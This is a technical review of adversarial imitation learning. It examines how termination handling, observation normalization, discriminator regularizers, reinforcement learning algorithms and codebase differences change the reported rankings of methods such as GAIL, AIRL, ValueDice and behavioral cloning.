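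Whether a method bootstraps at time limits can change its score enough to reverse a close ranking. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), bootstrapping at time limits raised total reward by about 10% to 20% on flat and rough ground. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports clear gains on Ant and HalfCheetah, where episodes often reach the limit, and notes that papers often don't document this choice.

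In imitation learning, the distinction between a true terminal state and a time limit also affects the demonstrations. A good Hopper expert is still upright at step 1,000, when the time limit ends the recording. If the code treats that cutoff as a true termination and adds an absorbing state, the discriminator learns that experts sometimes reach the same absorbing state as robots that fall. Kostrikov and colleagues' pseudocode avoids this by adding the absorbing state only after a true terminal state.

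For years, Gym, the toolkit through which most of these environments run, made the mistake easy by reporting the end of an episode with a single flag, "done". Version 0.26 replaced it with two flags, "terminated" and "truncated", because of bootstrapping, according to the interface text that OpenRL reproduces. A baseline taken from an older repository may therefore handle the last step of every full-length episode differently from the new method it is compared with.

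## Which discriminator and normalization choices decide results in adversarial imitation?

The treatment of episode endings is one of dozens of choices in an adversarial imitation program, and papers often change several at once. Kostrikov and colleagues' method, for example, replaced GAIL's reinforcement learning algorithm and added absorbing states and a discriminator penalty, so one could not tell from its scores alone which change had helped. In 2021 Orsini and colleagues at Google tried to separate such choices by writing one program in which each choice is a setting and training more than 500,000 policies with it.

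### What the study measured

The program has more than 50 settings, including a choice of four reinforcement learning algorithms and seven ways of restraining the discriminator. The team ran it on ten tasks. Five use the MuJoCo robots HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid with synthetic demonstrations, recorded from a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. The other five use Adroit, a simulated five-fingered hand that rotates a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. The door and the hammer each count as two tasks, one with synthetic demonstrations and one with a human operator's. For every task, the team took 11 demonstrations and kept only every twentieth step.

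In a wide first sweep, the team sampled 12,083 configurations per task, choosing each setting independently at random. They then removed the options that had clearly done badly, including PPO, and sampled another 25,334 configurations per task from the remaining options. Most of the conclusions come from this second sweep. Random sampling has an advantage over using a single baseline because it tests each value of a setting with thousands of combinations of the others.

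A configuration's score is its average return over the course of training, rescaled so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is the demonstrator. To rate one value of a setting, the team took all configurations with that value and reported the 95th percentile of their scores. The chance that 13 random configurations all fall below that line is

$$0.95^{13} \approx 0.51$$

So the 95th percentile is roughly the best score a researcher can expect after fixing that one value and trying 13 random combinations of the other settings.

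That is a realistic tuning budget, but a different budget could change the rankings. On Humanoid in the first sweep, the 90th percentile was 0.05, the 95th was 0.20 and the 99th was 0.49. Most configurations learned almost nothing, and someone who tried 69 configurations instead of 13 would expect to reach about 0.49, since $0.99^{69}$ is also about a half. A choice that works very well in a few combinations and badly in the rest ranks low at 13 tries and might rank first at 69. The measure also depends on which values are in the sweep. On Ant, the 95th percentile rose from 0.31 to 0.72 between the sweeps only because the weak options had been removed. Each configuration trained only one policy per task, so the top 5% includes lucky runs as well as good settings. Orsini and colleagues released the raw results with a notebook for analyzing them, so readers can recompute the rankings at another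 percentile.

### The reward formula

Five of the ten tasks can end early, and on all five a longer episode usually means better behavior. Without absorbing states, GAIL's reward $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than the alternatives on these tasks, which is consistent with its built-in bias toward long episodes. Adding absorbing states removed this advantage and changed which formula did best. AIRL's formula then did best on every task with synthetic demonstrations, $\log D$ was only marginally worse, and GAIL's formula fell behind on Humanoid and the pen task.

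A fourth reward formula, FAIRL, did so badly in the first sweep that Orsini and colleagues dropped it. FAIRL is a relative of AIRL and uses the reward $-h e^{h}$, where $h = \log D - \log(1-D)$ is the discriminator's raw output, or logit. This reward peaks at about 0.37 when $D$ is 0.27, falls to about −20 at $D = 0.9$, and reaches −455 at $D = 0.99$. They suspect that these extreme values caused the poor results, because capping the size of the reward helped FAIRL a lot and the other formulas hardly at all.

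*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with new code, PPO and 16 seeds. AIRL's formula slightly beat GAIL's on the MuJoCo robots, which had fixed-length episodes. It did poorly on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games whose episodes vary in length, and FAIRL did poorly on both MuJoCo and MinAtar.

By contrast, *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) used absorbing states in every experiment and still found GAIL's formula far better than AIRL's, except on HalfCheetah, where the gap was smaller. This may be because the paper set the discount to zero once the policy reached the absorbing state, so the learned reward for that state may have counted only once instead of repeating forever. That would leave most of the termination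 bias in place. If so, papers that report results "with absorbing states" may be using two different algorithms.

### Observation normalization

A robot's observations mix quantities of very different sizes, such as joint angles and velocities. Normalization puts them on one scale. For each number $s_i$ in the observation, Orsini and colleagues' program computes

$$\tilde{s}_i = \frac{s_i - \mu_i}{\max(\rho_i,\, 0.001)}$$

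where $\mu_i$ and $\rho_i$ are a mean and a standard deviation. In the "fixed" version these come from the demonstrations and never change. In the "online" version they come from everything the policy has encountered so far, so they drift during training.

Observation normalization often had a much larger effect than the reward formula or the reinforcement learning algorithm. It helped a lot on some tasks and hurt a lot on others, and which version of it worked better also differed between tasks. The study's list of best settings gives its value as "depends on the environment".

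No version of normalization may work best everywhere, because each can distort the discriminator's inputs in a different way. Suppose one joint hardly moves in the demonstrations, with a standard deviation of 0.002. Fixed normalization turns a policy error of 0.1 at that joint into an error of 50 units, and the discriminator can recognize the policy from that number alone. Online normalization would shrink the same error, because the policy's early movements widen the standard deviation, but it also gives the same posture different inputs at different points in training.

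The study normalized the inputs of either all the networks or none, so its results don't show which network benefits. Blondé and colleagues tested the networks separately, but only in one setup. Normalizing with running statistics was important for the policy and for the critic, the network that estimates future return, but it mostly hurt in the discriminator. If a paper reports only "we normalized observations", readers can't tell which networks received the normalized inputs.

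Actions also need a common scale. Orsini and colleagues' program rescales every action to lie between −1 and 1. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) describes a case without a common scale, in which GAIL performed poorly on a robot that plays Klask, a tabletop game where each player moves a magnetic peg to hit a ball. The expert policy could command at most 0.2 meters per second, while GAIL's policy could command 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps. When the team varied only the distance between peg and ball, $D$ moved from 0.50 to 0.52, which changes GAIL's reward by less than 0.05.

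Sohm and colleagues warn that the mismatch confounds this result, because the discriminator might tell the two players apart by speed alone. But the discriminator's accuracy was only 55–60%, when speed alone should allow nearly 100%. Its accuracy may have been low because the team froze it whenever its accuracy on the policy's data passed 75%. Rerunning GAIL with the expert's speed limit would help show whether the mismatch affected the result.

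One of the optimizations in the PPO code that Engstrom and colleagues studied divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread, but the reward function there is fixed. Blondé and colleagues tried two ways of normalizing returns with a learned reward. Neither helped, and on Hopper and Walker2d both did significantly worse than no normalization. They attribute this to the running statistics, which still reflect rewards from earlier versions of the discriminator and so are out of date while the reward is changing quickly.

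### The discriminator's size, inputs and extra terms

A discriminator with a single hidden layer gave the best results on all ten tasks, and the study's recommended configuration has 64 units in that layer. With synthetic demonstrations, giving the discriminator actions as well as states helped on most tasks, although states alone did almost as well. Starting the last layer with smaller weights made little difference. Drawing the policy's examples from as long a history as possible worked better than using only its latest behavior.

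AIRL adds two terms to a plain discriminator. The first is a shaping term, which splits the discriminator's output into

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s,a,s') + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $g$ and $h$ are separate networks (this $h$ is not the logit above). Over an episode, the $h$ terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T h(s_T) - h(s_0)$$

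The shaping term adds only a constant that depends on where the episode started, apart from a contribution from the last state, so it is unsurprising that it hardly affected scores.

The second addition is a logit shift, which builds the current policy into the classifier:

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a \mid s)} = \sigma\big(f - \log \pi(a \mid s)\big)$$

Subtracting the policy's log-density from $f$ to form the discriminator's logit hurt performance significantly, mainly in combination with SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that trains on stored experience. The subtraction makes sense if the current policy produced the actions given to the discriminator, but stored actions come from older policies. If the current policy gives an old action a density of $e^{-10}$, the subtraction adds 10 to the logit, and $D$ becomes 0.99995 unless $f$ has learned to cancel the shift. As the policy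 changes, $f$ has to keep relearning this correction.

AIRL includes these terms to recover a reward that still works when the environment changes. The benchmark scores in these two results do not measure that.

### The reinforcement learning algorithm underneath

PPO is close to on-policy, so it trains on fresh experience and then discards it. The study's other three algorithms, SAC, TD3 and D4PG (distributed distributional deterministic policy gradients), are off-policy and reuse stored experience many times. After the same number of environment steps, PPO performed much worse than the other three, which were about equal. A paper that runs its new discriminator loss on SAC and its GAIL baseline on PPO can therefore show a large gain even if the new loss has no effect.

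How much PPO's disadvantage matters depends on how long each step takes. On a physical robot, every step takes real time. The Klask simulator runs 20 million PPO steps in about 12 minutes on one graphics card, so a method that needs ten times as many steps may still be the convenient choice there.

Some settings within these algorithms also mattered more than which of the three off-policy algorithms was used. The discount factor was one of the most important settings in the study, and values from 0.97 to 0.99 worked on every task. Larger critics did significantly better, but the size of the policy network hardly mattered.

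Two popular ways of using the demonstrations helped little. Pretraining the policy with behavioral cloning gave it a good start, but it usually got worse quickly because the critic and discriminator were still random. Mixing expert steps into the policy's training data helped very slightly at best. On Humanoid, even one expert step for every 256 of the policy's own significantly lowered the score.

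### Restraining the discriminator

A discriminator that classifies too well gives the policy little to learn from. Suppose early in training $D$ is 0.0001 for a bad action and 0.0002 for a better one. GAIL's rewards are then about 0.0001 and 0.0002, a difference easily lost in noise. AIRL's formula gives −9.2 and −8.5, which are easier to tell apart. But no formula helps if the discriminator has memorized the recorded expert steps and gives a high output only there, because the policy then gets no extra reward for coming close to the expert.

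The discriminator's output can also be unstable. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) tested this on adversarial motion priors, a method for imitating recorded body movements, by pausing the policy while continuing to train the discriminator. The discriminator's predictions varied widely even though the behavior it was classifying had stopped changing.

Regularizers are the usual remedy. They make the discriminator smoother, weaker or less certain. Orsini and colleagues compared seven:

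| Regularizer | What it does | Best setting in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Charges a cost when the slope of the output differs from a target | Target slope 1 on most tasks, weight 1 |
| Spectral normalization | Divides each weight matrix by the most it can stretch an input | Same limit in all runs |
| Dropout | Sets random inputs and hidden units to zero during training | 50% of inputs, 75% of hidden units |
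| Weight decay | Shrinks the weights at every update | Coefficient 10, far above the usual values |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of expert and policy data with blended labels | Even spread of blends |
| PUGAIL | Assumes that some of the policy's data is already expert-like | Assumed share 70% |
| Entropy bonus | Favors uncertain outputs | Weight about 0.03 |

Gradient penalties and spectral normalization both aim at Lipschitz continuity, which means that the output cannot change faster than some fixed multiple of the change in the input. The gradient penalty adds this term to the discriminator's loss:

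$$\lambda \left( \lVert \nabla_{\hat{x}} f(\hat{x}) \rVert - k \right)^2$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is a random blend of an expert example and a policy example, $k$ is the target slope and $\lambda$ is the weight. The formula does not specify $f$, which Orsini and colleagues take to be the logit and Blondé and colleagues take to be the probability $D$. The slope of $D$ equals $D(1-D)$ times the slope of the logit, so $D$ is at most a quarter as steep as the logit. The same $k$ and $\lambda$ therefore impose different constraints in the two programs.

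Spectral normalization performed best overall in the 2021 study. Gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay were only slightly behind and about equal to each other. The team found this surprising because they had never seen dropout or weight decay used in an adversarial imitation paper. Regularization mattered more on the harder tasks, Humanoid and the Adroit hand.

### Why changing one setting at a time can mislead

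The best discriminator learning rate differed between regularizers, which complicates their ranking. For runs with no regularizer, with PUGAIL or with the entropy bonus, the best rate was $10^{-6}$. This is 2 to 2.5 orders of magnitude lower than the best rates for the reinforcement learning algorithms, which were between $10^{-4}$ and $3 \times 10^{-4}$. The other regularizers were not very sensitive to the discriminator's rate and worked well at $3 \times 10^{-5}$. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a very low rate is itself a regularizer, since a discriminator that learns slowly has less chance to overfit.

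An ablation, which removes one component and keeps everything else fixed, can exaggerate the importance of spectral normalization. Suppose a researcher tunes a method with spectral normalization, settles on a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, then switches the normalization off and sees the score collapse. This compares a tuned configuration with an untuned one, and a learning rate 30 times lower might have recovered most of the lost score.

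The regularizer also interacts with observation normalization, most visibly on Ant. That makes sense for regularizers that limit the discriminator's slope, because rescaling the inputs changes that slope.

Batch size, the number of stored steps in one update, is a simpler example of the same problem. The program fixes the average number of times each stored step is reused, so smaller batches mean more updates. With 256 reuses, a batch size of 64 gives four updates per environment step, and a batch size of 1,024 gives one update every four steps. Small batches looked better in this setup. The differences mostly vanished when the team compared batch sizes at one update per step, because the apparent benefit of small batches had come from the extra updates.

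### The dispute over gradient penalties

The best-known claim undermined by these interactions comes from Blondé and colleagues, who studied off-policy adversarial imitation. They concluded that a gradient penalty is both necessary and sufficient for near-expert performance, at least within their computing budget. Their policies came close to the expert with the penalty and earned almost no reward without it. Spectral normalization helped slightly and smoothing the expert labels helped considerably, but without the penalty the scores stayed far below the expert's.

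They also gave a reason why off-policy methods should need it. These methods train the critic by bootstrapping from its own estimates, so a sharp peak in the learned reward becomes a peak in the critic's estimates, and the policy then shifts toward that peak. An on-policy method that adds up rewards over long stretches of behavior averages such peaks out. Their on-policy experiments fit this account. GAIL still reached top performance without the penalty, and did so sooner on Ant and HalfCheetah, although the penalty gave the best results on Humanoid.

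The evidence came from one base configuration, with runs of 12 or 48 hours. Each experiment has five independent results, one per base seed. Blondé and colleagues count 80 effective seeds because each run uses 16 parallel workers, but those workers average their gradients and share a single set of weights.

Orsini and colleagues tested the claim by fixing most settings at their best values, retuning the discriminator's learning rate and the observation normalization for each regularizer and task, and then training 30 seeds. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, the runs without a regularizer performed excellently, and adding one gave little or no improvement. Blondé and colleagues had tested the penalty off-policy on these same four robots and a simple pendulum.

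In a later revision of their paper, Blondé and colleagues replied that dropout, weight decay and data augmentation such as mixup also make a network smoother, though less directly. On this reading, the two studies agree that the discriminator must be smooth and differ only on how to make it so. This accounts for the finding that ordinary regularizers work as well as gradient penalties, but not for the runs with no regularizer, unless the very low learning rate also kept those discriminators smooth. Measuring the slopes of those discriminators would test this.

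On current evidence, gradient penalties are not generally necessary for these four robots. The weaker claim that off-policy training needs some restraint on the discriminator remains plausible, since regularizers did help on Humanoid and the Adroit tasks.

### What newer methods add

Later work has made the ranking of regularizers look less general. Chirra and colleagues used a language model to search for a better reward formula. It proposed 200 candidates, and the winner, which they call DAIL (discovered adversarial imitation learning), is

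$$r(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(h)\,\big(\tanh(h) + 1\big)$$

with $h$ the logit. This reward stays between 0 and 1 and is almost zero for behavior that looks nothing like the expert's. They then compared DAIL with GAIL on three MinAtar games under five regularization schemes, with settings adopted from the 2021 study. A score of 1 is the expert's level.

| Regularizer | DAIL | GAIL | DAIL's lead |
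|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 | +0.20 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 | −0.12 |
| Spectral normalization | 0.80 | 0.32 | +0.48 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 | +0.12 |

Which method wins depends on the choice of regularizer, which is not part of either method. Spectral normalization was the best regularizer in the 2021 study, but in these runs it is by far the worst for GAIL. GAIL does best with no regularizer, which fits Blondé and colleagues' finding that on-policy imitation does not need the gradient penalty, since these runs used PPO, an on-policy algorithm.

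The paper's main comparisons use the gradient penalty, where DAIL leads by 0.12. That setup favors DAIL somewhat, because the search picked its formula from 200 candidates under fixed discriminator settings and ran on one of the three games. With each method's best regularizer, DAIL still leads, 0.96 to 0.85. This 0.11 lead supports the new formula better than the 0.48 lead under spectral normalization, which mostly reflects GAIL's collapse.

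Regularizing the discriminator also helps in a method that trains from recorded data and in which the policy and discriminator don't compete. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) added a regularizer to the discriminator of ISWBC, a form of behavioral cloning that uses a discriminator to weight its training examples. Scores on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant rose by 3 to 6 points, from between 67 and 82. Regularization hardly mattered on these robots in the 2021 study, so that study's finding may not carry over to other uses of a discriminator. The experiment does not rule out that a different learning rate would have raised scores as much.

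*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed an algorithm that penalizes both large rewards and large changes to the policy. It proved that, with fixed penalty strengths, the regularized gap to the expert shrinks at least as fast as a multiple of $1/K + 1/N$, where $K$ is the number of practice episodes and $N$ the number of demonstrations. The result gives a reason to regularize, but it does not establish whether a gradient penalty beats dropout or whether a slow discriminator would do as well.

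Ordinary practice has changed less. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) reports that spectral normalization appeared to make training more stable, but says that it did not rigorously test some features of this kind. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) takes its baselines from several code repositories and mostly keeps their default settings, so the methods it compares can also differ in normalization, regularizer and learning rate.

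### Synthetic and human demonstrations

Most of the experiments so far imitate a trained policy, because such demonstrations are cheap and plentiful. People behave differently. A person may pause to think, so that in a given state the most common action is to do nothing and the useful action is rare. A person's next move may also depend on things that the current state does not show. On the door and hammer tasks, Orsini and colleagues could compare the two sources directly, and several of the best choices changed:

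| Choice | Synthetic demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward formula | AIRL's | GAIL's |
| Discriminator input | States and actions | States without actions |
| Discriminator width | Little effect unless very small | Fewer units clearly better |
| Discriminator learning rate | Higher | Lower |
| Regularizer | Spectral normalization among the best | PUGAIL best, and regularizing helps more |

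The need for smaller, slower and more regularized discriminators suggests that a person's habits are easier to memorize than a trained policy's. The team offers a theoretical explanation for the change in reward formula. With an ideal discriminator and episodes of equal length, each formula makes the policy minimize a particular measure of distance between its behavior and the expert's. AIRL's measure is a KL divergence, which becomes infinite if the policy visits a state that the expert never visits. GAIL's is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit, so no single departure from the expert is penalized too heavily, and this helps when the policy can't match the expert exactly.

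An exact match may well have been impossible here, because the operators decided when the task was finished, while the policy always had to act for exactly 200 steps, and some human demonstrations were longer than that. To match the recorded states, the policy might have to make the same movement at a different speed, which would explain why ignoring the actions helped. Orsini and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say that two environments are too few for general conclusions.

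The scoring is another difficulty, because a score of 1 means matching the human's return, and the human returns were low. They were 796 on the door task, against 2,882 for the synthetic expert, and 3,071 on the hammer task, against 12,794. Some operators stopped before the door was fully open, and some of the hammer demonstrations were probably failures. The best final policies scored 3.73 on the door task and 5.55 on the hammer task, higher than the synthetic experts. A perfect imitator would have scored 1, so above 1 a higher score means less faithful imitation. The problem is smaller at the 95th percentile, which the team used for its comparisons and where the scores were 0.56 and 0.70, but a setting could still score higher by letting the policy finish a movement that the human had cut short.

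The experiment shows that a ranking based on synthetic demonstrations can fail on human ones, but it doesn't separate the effect of using human demonstrators from the effect of the mismatched episodes. That would require human demonstrations recorded under the same time limit as the policy.

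## Do rankings of imitation methods survive a change of codebase or a fair tuning budget?

Most researchers who need a baseline download an existing implementation and inherit its programmer's choices about rewards, normalization and episode endings. Two implementations of GAIL can therefore differ in many ways at once.

### One method in several programs

Freire and colleagues compared such programs on deliberately tiny tasks. They took GAIL from the imitation library, Stable Baselines (a general reinforcement learning library) and Justin Fu's repository, the reference code for AIRL. They took AIRL from imitation and Fu's repository. They left most settings at their defaults and trained each program for 500,000 steps with each of 15 seeds.

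Two tasks test for termination bias. In both, the policy can move back and forth between two states until ten steps have passed, or move to a third state and end the episode early. The best policy stays as long as possible in the task where each step earns a point, and leaves as soon as it can in the task where each step loses one.

| GAIL program | Each step earns a point | Each step costs a point |
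|---|---|---|
| imitation | Matches the expert | Worse than random |
| Stable Baselines | Matches the expert | Worse than random |
| Fu's repository | Worse than random | Matches the expert |

The learned reward tends to be negative in Fu's code and positive in the other two. Someone who tested a new method against GAIL on either task could report a clear win or find no room for improvement, depending on which repository they used.

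Other gaps are harder to explain. Stable Baselines' GAIL scored significantly below the other two on four tasks, including a grid world whose observations contain 20 irrelevant random numbers. On Parabola, where the policy must steer a moving point along a curve that changes every episode, imitation's AIRL came close to the expert and Fu's AIRL did worse than random. But Fu's version beat imitation's on a navigation task with randomly placed goals, so it isn't broken in general.

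The suite can also expose a flaw in a method's central idea. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert follows a path $\tau$ with probability proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$, where $R(\tau)$ is the path's total reward. This assumption treats luck as something the expert controls. The method did poorly on the RiskyPath task, where a shortcut leads to the goal half the time and to a penalty of 100 otherwise. Maximum causal entropy, a later version that accounts for chance, did well.

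Small tasks like these help locate faults because they have few components and run quickly enough to make 15 seeds practical. They are much weaker evidence about which method would perform best on a simulated robot. Freire and colleagues did no tuning, so a low score may also reflect a default setting that suits robots but not grid worlds. They also gave each method half a million expert steps, as many as it had training steps, whereas a typical GAIL experiment on MuJoCo uses about 200 expert steps. With that much data, behavioral cloning matched the expert on several tasks, including one on which most of the other methods fell short, but it was close to random on Parabola and on a task of sorting four numbers.

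### How a preference learner picks its questions

Freire and colleagues also used the suite to repair a program for learning from preferences. They used the true reward, instead of a person's judgment, to determine which of two clips was better. Some seeds reached expert level and others did little better than random.

They suspected the cause was how the program chose its clips. The clips came from the policy in training, which was learning to maximize the predicted reward. If the policy reaches a good state for the first time, the reward model's prediction there is arbitrary and probably lower than for a familiar, mediocre state, so training steers the policy away. No more clips come from the good state, and the prediction stays wrong.

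This account fits an odd result on a larger version of the noisy grid world, where the average return over 24 seeds was higher with 50 irrelevant inputs than with 5. The noise probably kept the policy's behavior varied, which gave the reward model more to learn from. With 500 irrelevant inputs, the task became too hard and the average return fell.

The team tried three small changes:

| Change | Result |
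|---|---|
| Train the policy more slowly | Modest gain on Branching |
| Take a random action 10% of the time when recording clips | About as good or substantially better on every task |
| Add a reward for steps that are rare in the clips | Large gains on some tasks, poor results on Parabola and the navigation task |

The Branching task requires ten correct binary choices in a row, so a random policy succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. Methods that learn from demonstrations are given the right path from the start. If a paper compared GAIL with preference learning on such a task, the result would depend heavily on how the preference learner explored. Changes to exploration don't alter the loss or the Bradley–Terry model, and a short description of the method could easily leave them out.

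On the two termination tasks, the preference program learned nothing because it compared clips of equal length, which always tie when every step has the same reward. The policy therefore trained on the reward produced by the network's random initial weights, which was sometimes good enough to match the expert.

### One library at two dates

Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) describe their library, *imitation*, as a source of reliable baselines. It implements seven algorithms with a common interface. GAIL and AIRL share most of their training code and differ only in the discriminator, and users can change the reinforcement learning algorithm without rewriting the rest. Most of the older packages surveyed in the paper offered only one or two imitation algorithms, and several worked only with TRPO.

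Automated tests cover 98% of the code. Tests of this kind catch crashes and wrong outputs but not a badly chosen learning rate, so the team also ran benchmarks with five seeds on robots with fixed-length episodes. imitation's *Benchmark Summary* gives later results, with ten runs per method on newer versions of the same tasks. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert, the two sets compare as follows:

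| Task | AIRL, 2022 | AIRL, later | GAIL, 2022 | GAIL, later | Cloning, 2022 | Cloning, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Hopper | 1.02 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Swimmer | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Walker2d | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

AIRL's performance on Ant was nearly random in 2022. Gleave and colleagues pointed out that they used the standard version of Ant, whereas the original AIRL paper had reported success on a custom one. AIRL's later score of 0.98 makes it unlikely that the method itself was the problem. On HalfCheetah, AIRL fell from a tie for first among these three methods to a clear last.

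The benchmarks don't isolate what changed between versions, and the tasks also changed. The expert's return on Hopper was 2,631 in 2022 and is about 204 in the later version, so the raw returns are not comparable. A paper that takes its AIRL baseline "from the imitation library" needs to give the release, the settings and the version of the task.

Behavioral cloning does well in both sets. Its later average is 0.93, against 0.94 for GAIL, although much of the adversarial imitation literature presents cloning as a weak method that GAIL improves on.

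### Why behavioral cloning looks weak

The GAIL paper kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration, and many later papers did the same. Much of behavioral cloning's poor reputation comes from this practice, which reduces four demonstrations of 1,000 steps to 200 examples.

*Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains why keeping only every twentieth step of the expert's recording hurts cloning so much. The MuJoCo robots are almost deterministic and start every episode in nearly the same posture. If the policy copies the expert's first action, it arrives almost exactly at the expert's second state, and a complete recording contains the right action for that state too. The policy can follow the recording to the end, so its errors have little chance to compound. When only every twentieth step is kept, one correct action takes the policy to a state with no recorded action,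 and it has to act without examples for 19 steps before it comes near the next one.

For environments with a finite number of states $|S|$, theory gives upper limits on how far cloning falls short of the expert. With $m$ demonstrations of length $H$, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they are

$$\frac{|S|\,H^2}{m} \ \text{ in general}, \qquad \frac{|S|\,H}{m} \ \text{ if transitions are deterministic}$$

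At $H = 1{,}000$ the limits differ by a factor of 1,000. They are worst cases for small discrete problems and can't predict a robot's score, but they show why the usual warning about compounding errors may not apply to these benchmarks. Missing steps affect adversarial methods less because these methods train in the environment and visit the states in between.

Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2021) point out in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* that subsampling is also different from having fewer demonstrations. A thousand examples can be one complete run or 50 steps from each of 20 runs, and the 20 runs usually cover a wider range of states. In practice, the effort lies in collecting the runs, and discarding 95% of each one does not reduce it. They conclude that results with and without subsampling are not directly comparable.

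### The case of ValueDice

ValueDice is a 2020 method that tries to match the expert's distribution of states and actions. Its inventors reported that it beat behavioral cloning when both had only recorded data, and that it needed less interaction than Discriminator-Actor-Critic when it could act in the environment. Li and colleagues reproduced both results with five seeds but found that neither was evidence for the method's new idea.

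The recorded-data comparison used one complete demonstration. When ValueDice has no access to the environment, its loss contains only states the expert visited, so like cloning it gets no guidance about any other state. Li and colleagues prove that when the discount factor is zero and the states are discrete, cloning's solution is also optimal for ValueDice. For a related method that minimizes the total absolute difference between the learner's and the expert's distributions, they prove that cloning's solution is the only optimum when there is one demonstration of fixed length.

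These proofs don't cover ValueDice as people use it, with a discount of 0.99 and neural networks. They do raise the question of why it scored higher. The learning curves suggested an answer, because cloning did well early in training and then got worse, a typical sign of overfitting. ValueDice's code included a regularizer on the network's weights and the cloning baseline had none. Li and colleagues added weight decay to cloning, which for a policy network $f_\theta$ means minimizing

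$$\sum_{(s,a)} \lVert f_\theta(s) - a \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Even a small penalty brought cloning level with ValueDice and close to the expert. ValueDice without its regularizer performed poorly. Those two extra runs supply the missing combinations, and they assign most of the published lead to the regularizer.

The original baseline was also handicapped by its network, which produced both an average action and a spread around it from the same hidden layers. In Li and colleagues' tests, this made cloning perform very badly. They instead used a network that outputs only the action. The original design was meant to make the comparison fair, since ValueDice's policy also outputs a spread, but using the same architecture for both methods put cloning at a disadvantage.

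The claim about practice in the environment depends on whether the demonstrations are subsampled, a preprocessing choice that also reverses the ranking of ValueDice and Discriminator-Actor-Critic. With one complete demonstration, ValueDice beat Discriminator-Actor-Critic, but its curves looked much the same with and without access to the environment, so practice was probably contributing little. With ten demonstrations reduced to every twentieth step, ValueDice failed and Discriminator-Actor-Critic still worked.

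Li and colleagues suspect that ValueDice fails there because it lacks a target network, a slowly changing copy of the critic that stabilizes bootstrapping. Adding one would test this directly. They stress that ValueDice's ideas may still be useful. They mostly criticize the benchmark, on which a regularized version of the simplest method performs nearly as well as the expert after training on a single demonstration.

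### A tenfold gain with several causes

Discriminator-Actor-Critic became a standard baseline because Kostrikov and colleagues, who introduced it, reported that it needed about ten times fewer environment steps than GAIL on average. GAIL with TRPO can take 25 million steps to converge. In one of their examples, replacing TRPO with PPO cut this to about 10 million, a 2.5-fold reduction with no change to the imitation method.

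The new method replaced TRPO with TD3 and trained both the policy and the discriminator on stored experience, updating each once per environment step. The GAIL baseline ran on its original code, so it also lacked the new method's absorbing states and gradient penalty.

The tenfold figure is a fair comparison of how much practice a robot needs with each complete system, and Kostrikov and colleagues present training on stored experience as one of their contributions. But the figure doesn't show that better reward handling speeds up learning, because the reinforcement learning algorithm changed at the same time. In a later sweep by Orsini and colleagues, PPO lagged far behind three off-policy algorithms after the same number of steps, which suggests that the change of algorithm accounts for much of the gain. Running GAIL's original reward on TD3, without absorbing states, would give a better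 estimate of how much.

### Equal budgets, opposite advice

The obvious remedy is to implement every method in one codebase, with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and tuning budget. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank did this twice and reached different conclusions the second time.

The first version of *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, from August 2021, used PPO and the PyBullet simulator. Each method got 20 rounds of automatic tuning and then five seeds. The best performer was GMMIL (generative moment matching imitation learning), and the paper recommended non-adversarial methods. GMMIL replaces the discriminator with a fixed measure of similarity $k$. If $x$ is a state and action, $x^*_i$ are the $M$ expert examples and $x_j$ are $N$ examples from the policy, the reward is

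$$r(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} k(x, x^*_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x, x_j)$$

The policy receives a higher reward for behavior that resembles the expert's and a lower reward for behavior that resembles its own recent experience. This removes one source of instability, because no second network trains against the policy.

The rewritten version, published in 2023, used SAC, the MuJoCo robots and a public set of complete demonstrations. Each method got 30 rounds of tuning for each number of demonstrations. The search judged a configuration by its worst result across the four robots, and Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank then trained the winner with ten seeds for a million steps. The returns below leave out two methods that also failed:

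| Method | Demonstrations | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 5 | 5,439 | 11,239 | 3,518 | 5,110 |
| GAIL | 25 | 5,558 | 11,392 | 3,468 | 5,056 |
| PWIL | 5 | 3,168 | 10,776 | 3,530 | 3,679 |
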